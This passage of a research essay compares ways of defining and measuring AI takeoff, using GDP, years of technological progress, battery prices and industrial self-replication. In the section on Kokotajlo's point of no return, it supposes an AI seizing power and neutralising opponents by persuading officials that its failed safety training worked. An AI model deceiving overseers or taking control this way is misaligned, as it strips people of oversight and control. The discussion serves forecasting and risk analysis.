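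Trammell gives an extreme example in which measured growth falls below its original rate after full automation. The economy at first makes only one good, and output grows by 2% a year. An advance then fully automates production of that good and makes a new good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have about as much of the old good as they want, so they spend all the gains on the new one, and the old good's share of spending falls to 1/67. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new one stops growing. Measured growth is then 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year.

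Without the new good, measured growth would have been 100% a year, though people would have been worse off. Inventing something that people want can therefore lower measured growth enough that, by Christiano's test, no takeoff has occurred.

The example depends on convenient assumptions about what people want and which good stops improving. Trammell doesn't consider the example a strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks it much more likely than not that advanced AI will eventually push world growth above 10% a year. Riedel argued that the result comes from the assumed preferences rather than from automation or new goods. He expected rapid growth as long as some people had ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. He suggested measuring physical quantities such as energy use directly to track changes that matter regardless of what people are willing to pay.

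### AI in today's statistics

These problems already affect how statisticians measure AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that spending on computing for AI in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, more than 140% a year. It estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Most of the difference comes from falling prices. They found that the price per token of the cheapest model at each level of performance fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. Models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the number of answers per dollar grew about 16-fold. Spending grew about 2.4-fold, so the output from running AI models grew about 39-fold. The output from training them grew more slowly.

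Official statistics show little of this. When a law firm buys $1 million of AI services and sells $10 million of legal work, GDP counts only the $10 million, because the AI services are an intermediate input. Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate "AI GDP", which would treat AI as an economy that trades with the human one.

Statisticians try to account for improvements in products. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes "hedonic" adjustment, which compares the prices of products with the same characteristics. The official US price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, although people didn't pay three-quarters less for a computer. AI has improved much faster than computers did over that period. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that agencies often value a company's own AI systems by what they cost to make, using general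 software price indices. If a system becomes twice as useful at the same cost, the statistics can fail to reflect the improvement.

Measured GDP growth could depend heavily on the choice of index. As a rough example, suppose the US economy produces $30 trillion a year, all AI output counts as final output, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. If AI output grew by 2,000% between 2024 and 2025, it would add about 6% to GDP at 2024 prices but only 0.7% at 2025 prices. The US chained index takes a geometric average of the two, which gives 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the effect, since most AI output is an intermediate input. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the quality adjustment may also be too generous, because better benchmark scores may not be worth proportionately more to users.

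Outsiders can still observe output more easily than intelligence, since governments publish figures for it and economists can check one another's methods. To settle a question about takeoff, though, they would have to agree in advance on an index and a source, then wait for the figures. If output were doubling every year, the economy would grow by 41% during a six-month publication delay.

### The point of no return

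Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, made a more basic objection in 2020. He argued that even perfect output figures would be a poor guide to what people worried about AI want to know. They care most about the *point of no return*, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. This might be the day an AI takes power, but it could come years earlier, and people would probably lose their influence gradually.

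Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that can transform the economy appears in January 2030, and businesses take four years to deploy it. Suppose also that AI that can seize power appears in January 2032 and takes six months to do so. The point of no return would then come in July 2032, 18 months before growth accelerates in January 2034, even though the economically useful AI appeared first.

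Kokotajlo gave several reasons to think that the point of no return might come first:

- Taking power may need less AI. To automate most jobs, AI has to be cheaper than people, but a single system that costs $1 million a day could be worth running as the secret adviser to a political faction.
- Taking power may be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while companies need time to design products, build factories and displace established competitors.
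- An AI may only have to neutralise its opposition. If its safety training had failed, it could win by persuading officials that the training had worked, which many respected people might already believe.
- People could cause the loss of control themselves, by using AI to win arguments about its safety or by spreading persuasion tools that made everyone reason worse.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, so that it had little effect on the economy.
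- AI might speed up research so much that, by the time one invention had raised growth, laboratories had already produced something far more dangerous.

He did not claim this order was certain, and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerated. Christiano was unconvinced because he expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one generation and speed up the economy before a substantially better one arrived.

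Kokotajlo also described two futures that he thinks Christiano's definition misclassifies. In one, companies take years to deploy AI widely enough to affect world output. Weaker systems are already very profitable, there have been plenty of minor disasters, and everybody is alarmed. A dangerous AGI then takes control quickly, and research accelerates so much that annual growth jumps from 3% to 300%, with no period of growth around 30%. Under Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

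In the other, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AGI. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $88 million a year if it thinks continuously at human speed. It is far too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Because of the cost and the remaining restrictions on the AGI, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, though people lose control with little warning.

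The critique is persuasive against using output as an early warning of danger. It is a weaker objection to using output to measure impact takeoff, because the speed of economic change still matters for wages, taxes and competition between countries.

The point of no return is also much harder to observe than output. If an AI had persuaded officials that its safety training had worked, they would think things were going well. People might identify the date only long afterwards, if anyone could still investigate, so forecasters can't use it to resolve a question.

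### Europe's empires and the growth of output

Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He thought people elsewhere could do little by 1700 to stop Europeans from dominating the world, although output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times as fast. On Kokotajlo's reading of history, that comparison implies that the equivalent of the colonial conquests would happen before growth noticeably accelerated.

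Christiano answered with estimates of population, which was a reasonable guide to output when most people lived near subsistence.

| Period | World population growth per year | UK population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 1000 | 0.08% | – |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% |

These rates look tiny, but Christiano pointed out that growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have risen about 4,000-fold, while typical estimates of the actual rise are around 50-fold. He reckoned that growth was already unusually fast before 1700, especially in Britain.

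Kokotajlo replied that his figures for world output showed similar or faster growth in some earlier centuries, including the 14th, so an observer in 1700 might have dismissed the acceleration as noise or recovery. Christiano thought the comparison should cover periods long enough to include both disasters and the recoveries from them. Kokotajlo decided the example was weaker evidence for a gap between output and the point of no return than he had thought, but he still found such a gap plausible.

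Part of the disagreement was about how obvious an acceleration has to be. In Christiano's modern version of the history, US output doubles in 15 years, then again in seven, and an observer recognises a new era only at the end of the second doubling. He wouldn't find that surprising, and the world would already be changing dramatically during those seven years. The example is also a reason to watch the leading countries, because world totals can hide an acceleration that begins in only a few places. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country would be a better measure than gross world product.

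### Five conditions in place of growth

Kokotajlo proposed to define slow takeoff by how far five conditions hold in the "crucial period" leading up to the first major point of no return:

- *Warning shots*: AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from before it causes a catastrophic one.
- *Heterogeneity*: the important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being versions of the same model.
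- *Risk awareness*: many more people are very worried about AI.
- *Multipolarity*: many projects have advanced AI, rather than a few.
- *Craziness*: the world is changing quickly and strangely, partly because of other new technologies.

An outsider could observe some of this through polls on how worried people are and news reports of accidents. It is harder to tell how many projects are near the frontier if companies keep their best systems secret, or whether two companies' systems would fail in the same way. Observers could also disagree about whether an accident was serious enough to count as a warning shot, and about how crazy the world had become.

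Even with full information, people applying the definition would need a way to combine the answers. For example, the definition doesn't determine whether takeoff was slow if there were many warning shots and widespread alarm but only one company had advanced AI. It also covers only the crucial period, which ends at the point of no return, so people who can't tell when that point comes can't tell which years to examine.

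Kokotajlo conceded that his definition had no precise resolution criteria. He preferred to start with what people care about and try to make it precise, rather than start with a precise measure of something they don't care about. He later accepted that the list was incomplete, and suggested that the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better measure than GWP, though still not a great one. Investors can respond to expected profits years before those profits affect output, and anyone can look up a share price. But share prices also depend on interest rates and competition, and shareholders may not profit from a change that matters enormously to everyone else.

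### Counting the work people can do

In *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Vojtěch Kovařík (2019) also began with what people need from a slow takeoff, but kept Bostrom's endpoints of human-level AI and superintelligence. He proposed measuring how much useful alignment work people can do between them, instead of how much time passes.

If AI makes people more productive, they can do a lot of work in little calendar time. A thousand researchers working normally for two years do 2,000 researcher-years of work. If AI made each of them 100 times as effective, they could do almost as much in a week. Kovařík imagines an extreme case in which human-level AI consists of simulated people who fully share humanity's goals. Superintelligence might then follow within days, but the simulated people would think so fast that humanity could remain in control throughout.

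He suggested two illustrative measures: the total output that comes from people during the interval, and the number of AI safety papers published in it. He described both as anecdotal and hoped someone would find a better one. Outsiders could count papers easily, but a thousand poor papers might contribute less than one good one, and AI could make papers easy to produce without making them useful. Measuring people's output separately would require deciding how to divide credit when people and AI work together.

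Someone replying to Kovařík pointed out that people often achieve far more in a crisis than anyone thought possible, as they did in the Second World War, so the amount of work in a given period is hard to predict. Nobody knows how much alignment work is enough, either. An interval that allows 2,000 researcher-years of work is comfortable if the problem takes 500, but far too short if it takes 50,000. Before counting the work, an outsider would also have to decide when AI had reached human level and when it had become superintelligent.

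## The rate of progress in physical technology

Cotra's 2026 proposal measures takeoff by how fast physical technology improves, rather than by the time between a start point and an end point. Her unit is the average pace at which scientists and engineers made discoveries and improved processes over roughly the past 20 years, in fields such as hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI becomes able to automate all the intellectual work in those fields sometime in 2028, and asks how many "years of progress" at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring.

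An answer of 1 means that technology keeps improving at the same rate as before, and an answer of 10 means that it advances as far in one year as people alone would have taken it in ten.

The supposition about 2028 is itself a capability threshold, and people could argue about whether AI had crossed it. But it serves only to make forecasts comparable, by having all forecasters assume the same AI on the same date. Anyone could measure the rate of progress in any year without deciding how intelligent the AI was.

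### Three curves

Cotra sketches three views of what happens to physical technology after 2028.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself through software alone and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies like molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects molecule by molecule), which would have taken people centuries.

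On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have automated the physical industries that AI depends on, such as chipmaking. The acceleration is therefore more gradual, but it starts earlier, because physical technology speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

The third view, which Cotra attributes to most sceptics of extinction risk, is that there will be no takeoff. Automating science would speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

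The figures below are invented to show the shape of each view.

| Calendar year | Fast | Slow | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2028 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2029 | 300 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 50 | 1.3 |

In 2027 and 2028, physical technology improves faster in the slow takeoff than in the fast one, much as Christiano's slow takeoff brings economic upheaval sooner. Cotra says AI's own abilities, by contrast, would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029 in the fast takeoff. She charts physical technology rather than AI's abilities because she thinks it better shows how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies.

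### What one number would explain

Cotra thinks this rate underlies a huge range of disagreements about AI, including whether the first country to develop AGI could impose its will on all the others. If technology advances by 1.2 years per year, a six-month lead in AI amounts to about seven months of weapons development. At 10 years per year it amounts to five years, and at 400 years per year, two centuries.

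Another question is whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct. This is much easier to believe if AI can quickly design a plague that kills everyone and self-replicating computers that let it survive without us. A third is whether to slow AI down. Cotra thinks a delay is clearly worthwhile if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. Someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to economic growth has much less reason to want a delay.

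Different estimates of this rate seem to explain the dispute about national leads best, although a country's lead also depends on whether it can manufacture the weapons it designs and whether rivals steal the designs. They explain less of the dispute about extinction. An AI that persuades officials to trust it, as in Kokotajlo's example, needs no new physical technology, so someone who expects slow progress in batteries and spacecraft could still be very worried. A person who thinks alignment will turn out to be easy could also be fairly calm while expecting centuries of progress in a month.

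### From prices to years of progress

For a technology whose price falls by a steady percentage, the conversion is simple:

years of progress = ln(this year's price ÷ last year's price) ÷ ln(usual ratio of one year's price to the last)

Battery prices are well documented. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a decline of about 16% a year. At that rate, the price halves in about four years. If it halved in a single year, that year would therefore contain about four years of progress.

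The measured rate of progress depends on what counts as improvement. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that earlier estimates of the annual fall in cost ranged from 8.8% to 29%. Their own estimate for battery cells from 1992 to 2016 was 13% a year. Batteries also came to store more energy in the same volume, which matters a great deal in phones and cars. Counting that improvement as well raised their estimate to 17% a year.

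| Usual fall per year | Years of progress if the measured price halves |
|---|---|
| 8.8% (lowest earlier study) | 7.5 |
| 13% (cells, energy capacity only) | 5.0 |
| 16% (packs, 2010 to 2025) | 4.0 |
| 17% (cells, counting energy density) | 3.7 |
| 29% (highest earlier study) | 2.0 |

Forecasters would have to agree in advance on which row to use. The choice of row matters less than the choice of price index does for world output, because the most extreme rows differ by less than a factor of four. But it could still make a slow takeoff look like no takeoff.

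Prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Battery pack prices fell 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). In 2026 they rose 5%, which Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* attributes to tariffs, changes in Chinese tax policy and soaring demand for batteries that store grid electricity. With a 16% baseline, the formula gives 1.3 years of progress in 2024, 0.5 in 2025 and −0.3 in 2026, although battery technology did not get worse in 2026. For that year, the formula gives −0.9 in North America, where tariffs helped push prices up by 16%, and +0.2 in Europe, where prices fell 4%.

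Some year-to-year variation in the rate of progress is normal. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. In this model, cost changes each year by the usual amount plus a random shock, and the shock carries over into later years. One year's departure from the usual change is therefore weak evidence of a new trend unless it is very large.

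### Jumps in single technologies

Researchers had already used years of progress to measure sudden advances. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace, Kokotajlo and two colleagues looked for technologies that had leapt ahead of their own trend. They picked a measure for each technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, worked out the past rate of improvement, and compared each new record with what that rate predicted.

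In a worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the jump puts the technology 95 years ahead of schedule.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many of these depended on sparse data or a doubtful past trend. The researchers considered only ten events to have produced a clear jump of more than a century. Grace (2020) counted another five that produced clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Because the researchers chose trends likely to contain jumps, these results are at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Chess programs, telecommunications and particle accelerators had no jumps of even ten years on the measures the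 researchers used.

An invention with no earlier price can be measured by how well it does an old job, as the study does with nuclear weapons. Atomic bombs had no price in 1940, but armies already had explosives, so the two can be compared by energy released per unit of weight. By that measure, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

But the result depends on which job you choose. The same researchers found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons caused a jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but the decline in American deaths from the disease did not get even ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

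The result also depends on the shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising.

Some inventions, such as a working copy of a human brain, have nothing earlier to compare them with. Forecasters could ask experts beforehand when they would expect each one without AI, and then measure how early it arrived. If the experts said 2150 and it came in 2030, it would be 120 years early. But experts have little evidence for predicting the date of something so far away, and many would say "never".

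### An average across fields

Cotra's measure averages over many fields, so it is much harder to speed up than any single trend. Single trends have accelerated dramatically without AI. The highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting (carried current with no resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year before a new ceramic material broke the record in 1987. AI Impacts found that it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year afterwards. That is about 14 years of progress per year at the earlier rate, while the rest of the world carried on as normal.

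Measuring each field against its own past pace solves part of the problem of combining fields, because an average of their raw improvement rates would mostly reflect software. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divides almost the whole US patent system into 1,757 kinds of technology and estimates how fast each improves. The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for some network software. At those rates, performance takes about 37 years to double in the slowest field and less than a year in the fastest.

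However, converting price changes into years of progress gives noisier results for slow fields. A 5% rise in price is equivalent to losing 0.3 years of progress in batteries, but about two and a half years in a technology whose price usually falls by 1.9% a year. Most fields also have no direct record to convert. Researchers had reliable measurements of performance for only about 30 technologies, so Singh and his colleagues estimated rates of progress from how central each technology's patents are in the network of patent citations.

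Anyone applying this measure still has to choose between the mean and the median. Suppose spacecraft advance by 100 years in one year, perhaps because of a single new engine, while Cotra's other five fields advance by two years each. The mean is about 18 years of progress and the median is two. The median seems closer to what she has in mind, since one new engine isn't a takeoff. But it also wouldn't reflect a revolution confined to robotics and computer hardware, which might matter more than the other four fields together. Publishing both figures would help, as would deciding beforehand which technologies belong to each field.

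### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, if companies keep scaling it up and nobody agrees to slow down. The decade would start soon after AI can match human researchers, and each year would bring an average of ten years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that speed. Barnett, however, counted MacAskill as a sceptic of takeoff.

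They reach this figure by working out how much research effort a century in a decade would take, and then asking whether AI could supply it. They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- S is research effort, measured as a number of researchers.
- A is the level of technology so far.
- α is a constant.
- λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work. Doubling the researchers raises the pace by only 68%.
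- β, which they set at 2.4, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. In the long run, that gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which counts as one normal year of progress. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. To sustain that pace, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas are getting harder to find ten times as fast. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, times its starting level.

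MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Better algorithms and more chips for running AI still increase research effort fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the model, that yields more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

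The margin is so large that the exact inputs hardly matter. The model itself is the weak point, because its values for λ and β come from a period of about 85 years in which research effort rose roughly 20-fold, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a ten million-fold rise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is also broader than Cotra's, because it covers scientific and intellectual advances of every kind. They note that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine stood still. AI could therefore produce that much progress while Cotra's number stayed in single figures. The difference is already visible, since AI is now proving famous theorems while battery prices are rising.

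AI researchers are divided about a similar claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median was in the same range in earlier rounds of the survey.

### Whether the old pace would have held

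The same model suggests that technology kept improving at the old pace only because the world kept adding researchers. If research effort had stopped growing, the pace in the model would have dropped to about 63% of its old level after 20 years.

A reading of 1 could therefore mean that AI had done nothing or that it had prevented a long slowdown, and Cotra's description of the no-takeoff view allows for both. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing the actual pace with the pace people would have managed without it, which nobody can observe. The past pace is on record, so it makes a better unit. The choice matters little for large numbers. If people alone would have slowed to 63% of the past pace, ten years of progress per year becomes 16, and both figures represent a dramatic acceleration.

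It is also uncertain whether research sets the pace. Prices tend to fall as manufacturers make more of something, and Ziegler and Trancik found that battery cells became 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If production itself causes the fall, halving the price would require making another 7.6 times as many cells as the world has made so far, so better designs would not be enough without factories. But the same prices fell 40% with each doubling of battery patents, which suggests that ideas drive the fall.

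Past data can't easily separate these explanations, because production and patents have mostly both risen over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate costs over time with forecasts that extrapolate them over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Singh and his colleagues cite a study of military products in the Second World War, when output surged. That study attributed falling costs about equally to production and to the passage of time. If that holds elsewhere, AI that only thinks could directly speed up about half of the process.

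### How long experiments take

Research also requires people to build things and see whether they work. If unavoidable experiments account for a tenth of the time that progress takes now, even infinitely fast thinking can speed up progress only tenfold. Making a century of progress in a decade is possible only if everything that AI can't speed up fits within that tenth. Making it in a month, as on the fast view, would require all of that to fit within less than a thousandth of the current time.

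MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this. They split research effort into thinking, weighted 70%, and physical work and equipment, weighted 30%, and assume that the physical part never grows. By their formulas, AI would then have to increase thinking roughly 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

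This version assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, they consider a more pessimistic model, suggested by Trammell, in which some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the rate of progress. With ten million times the effort, technology grows at 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% that this version treats as normal. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

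It may be weaker than they suggest, because effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it grows steadily until then, the average pace is about seven times normal, or 70 years of progress in ten. In the aggressive scenario, the total is about 130 years. Neither figure accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

A simulation from November 2026 provides a different argument for limits. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled research as a search through 100 hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others. Most settings also include many hypotheses that lead nowhere. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best one available instead of picking at random, which is 10% for a "regular" agent and 90% for a superintelligent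 one. A test takes one unit of time in digital settings and 100 in physical ones, regardless of the agent's intelligence. In some settings the agent must also wait for permission to test certain hypotheses.

| Setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known already, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| 70% known already, 75% duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
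| Digital, 10% known, 90% duds | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with permissions | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 10% known, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with permissions | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Intelligence helps a lot when most hypotheses are bad, but little when most are good, because then even a random choice often succeeds. Even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, about 95 times as long as in the digital one. Luuk argues that fast takeoff needs both a big advantage and quick tests, and that these rarely occur together in the physical world.

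The superintelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast as human scientists because the simulation assumes that it chooses hypotheses deliberately 90% of the time, compared with 10% for humans. When nearly all hypotheses fail, random choices rarely succeed, so an agent's success rate is close to the share of its choices that are deliberate. The simulation doesn't test whether the 10% figure is right for human scientists. Against an agent that chooses almost entirely at random, the superintelligent agent finished up to 82 times as fast.

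If the regular agent represents today's scientists, the physical setting without permissions gives almost nine years of progress per year, or nearly a century per decade. Luuk argues against takeoffs lasting from minutes to weeks, and the argument has some force there, but it does little to weaken the case for Cotra's slow takeoff.

People who expect a fast takeoff would mainly object to the fixed length and number of the tests. A superintelligence might run thousands of experiments at once, replace many of them with simulations, or invent instruments that give answers sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if experiments were what limited progress, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones and analysing the results. Luuk replies that a new method needs testing too. But Luuk accepts that later tests could be much faster once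 the method works, and that the simulation leaves this out.

Bostrom went further and argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. The example is weaker than it looks, because much of that delay came from designing, funding and building a powerful enough accelerator. A society with better engineers could have done that sooner, but it would still have taken time.

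The disagreement is about how many physical steps have to happen one after another, and how short each can be. A technology that needs 20 successive experiments of two weeks each takes 40 weeks. If better theory cuts the number to five and better equipment cuts each to two days, it takes ten days. Chemists can often shorten a reaction, but a test of whether a material lasts for ten years is harder to speed up. The number and length of steps probably vary a lot between Cotra's fields, and nobody knows them for molecular nanotechnology because nobody has built it. Centuries of progress within days would require almost every step to be short in almost every field, so that claim seems much harder to defend than a century of progress within a decade.

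### Whether the measure could warn anyone

On the fast view, Cotra's number would change far too late to serve as a warning. AI might automate science in July 2028, become vastly superhuman by December and create centuries' worth of new technology by the following February. BloombergNEF publishes its battery survey towards the end of each year, so the 2028 survey would show an ordinary year, and the change would be obvious before the next one came out.

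Prices are also a late sign of progress, because they describe products already on sale. A better battery has to get from the laboratory to a factory before it can affect prices, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort shows up as technological progress. Laboratory records, such as the most energy stored per kilogram of battery, would improve sooner. But a company or government that was far ahead, especially in weapons, might not publish them.

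The measure is more useful in a slow takeoff, where the pace picks up before AI has taken over all the thinking, but the first signs would still be easy to miss. Battery readings have recently swung from 1.3 to −0.3 within two years, so a true rise from 1 to 2 could be mistaken for noise, though a rise from 1 to 10 could not. Averaging over many technologies would only partly help, since tariffs and recessions affect many prices at once. Averaging over several years would also help, but in a slow takeoff people may not get much more warning than that.

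A normal rate of progress would not rule out a fast takeoff. Until the fast curve accelerates, it and the no-takeoff curve both stay at about one year of progress per year, so somebody who watched only batteries and spacecraft could not tell them apart.

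## Energy, robots and industry that runs without people

Some measures of takeoff count physical things, such as units of electricity or robots in factories, so they need no price index. They also track how much is produced, which the pace of research leaves out. AI might design a century's worth of better batteries and robots, but most people's lives would change little until factories made them in large numbers.

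The most ambitious of these measures is how long a stock of machines takes to build an equal stock. If robots can build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need, industry can grow without more human workers. Very fast growth of this kind is usually called an *industrial explosion*.

### The reinvestment calculation

Suppose a robot and its share of a factory and a power plant take T years to produce output worth as much as they cost. If their owners reinvest all of that output, they will have twice as many machines after T years. If they reinvest only a share s of it, the stock takes longer to double:

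doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + s)

In the table below, T is one year.

| Share reinvested | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Doubling time if a tenth of the machines wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 year | 1,024-fold | 1.1 years |
| Half | 1.7 years | 58-fold | 2.1 years |
| A fifth | 3.8 years | 6-fold | 7.3 years |

Diverting half the output to houses, food or weapons delays the first doubling by only about eight months, but after ten years the stock of machines is about one-eighteenth as large as it would be with full reinvestment. These figures assume that new machines all start work at the end of the year. If each one starts as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in about 0.7T with full reinvestment and 1.4T with half.

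T is hard to estimate, and the price of a robot is a poor guide to it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But the number of robots couldn't keep doubling every six weeks, because making them also takes steel, machine tools, buildings and electricity, and industry can't expand the supply of those nearly as quickly. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, the time each industry needs to replace its own capital limits how fast the whole economy can grow. With current technology, energy production sets the tightest limit.

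### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise over five years would mean output doubling about every 18 months. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the stock of automated machines doubles about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks.

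The first stage can't continue for long, since the number of human workers still limits it. The estimate for the second stage has much better evidence than the estimate for the third, because governments already collect data on what industries need to produce things. The third-stage estimate depends largely on comparisons with living things. Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself within hours, but not that anyone could build a bacterium-like machine that also makes useful products.

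Binder used these data to make his own estimate. *Input-output tables* record what each industry buys from every other, for example how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. He took the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and added figures for how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He then replaced all human labour with robots and computer chips, and assumed no other new technology. The calculation looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest:

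x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is the yearly output of every industry.
- A is what each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as materials and power.
- D is what it needs to replace worn-out machines and buildings.
- B is the stock of machines and buildings that it needs per dollar of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate of the whole economy.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of machinery and requires a stock of machinery worth 50 cents. That leaves 40 cents a year for building new machinery, so T, the time the stock takes to reproduce itself, is 50/40 = 1.25 years.

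In the fastest-growing mix, every industry grows at the same rate, so total output takes the same time to double whatever prices are used to add it up. This avoids the index problem only once the economy has reached that mix. A real economy would start with a different one, and while robot production grew much faster than electricity, measured growth would again depend on how much weight people gave to each.

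*The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the more technical version of Binder's analysis, estimates that the economy would double in about 11 months if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency. Construction delays, poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply raise this to 1.2 years, and allowing for people's consumption raises it to about 2.2 years in one illustration. The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, and factories run only as hard as they do today, the economy doubles in just over two years with full reinvestment.

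Today's economy has similar machines but takes decades to double. Binder says this is because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them.

### What could slow it down

Mines would have to dig poorer ores as the economy grew. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. But mining is only about 1% of output, so this hardly affects the total. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Running the economy on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

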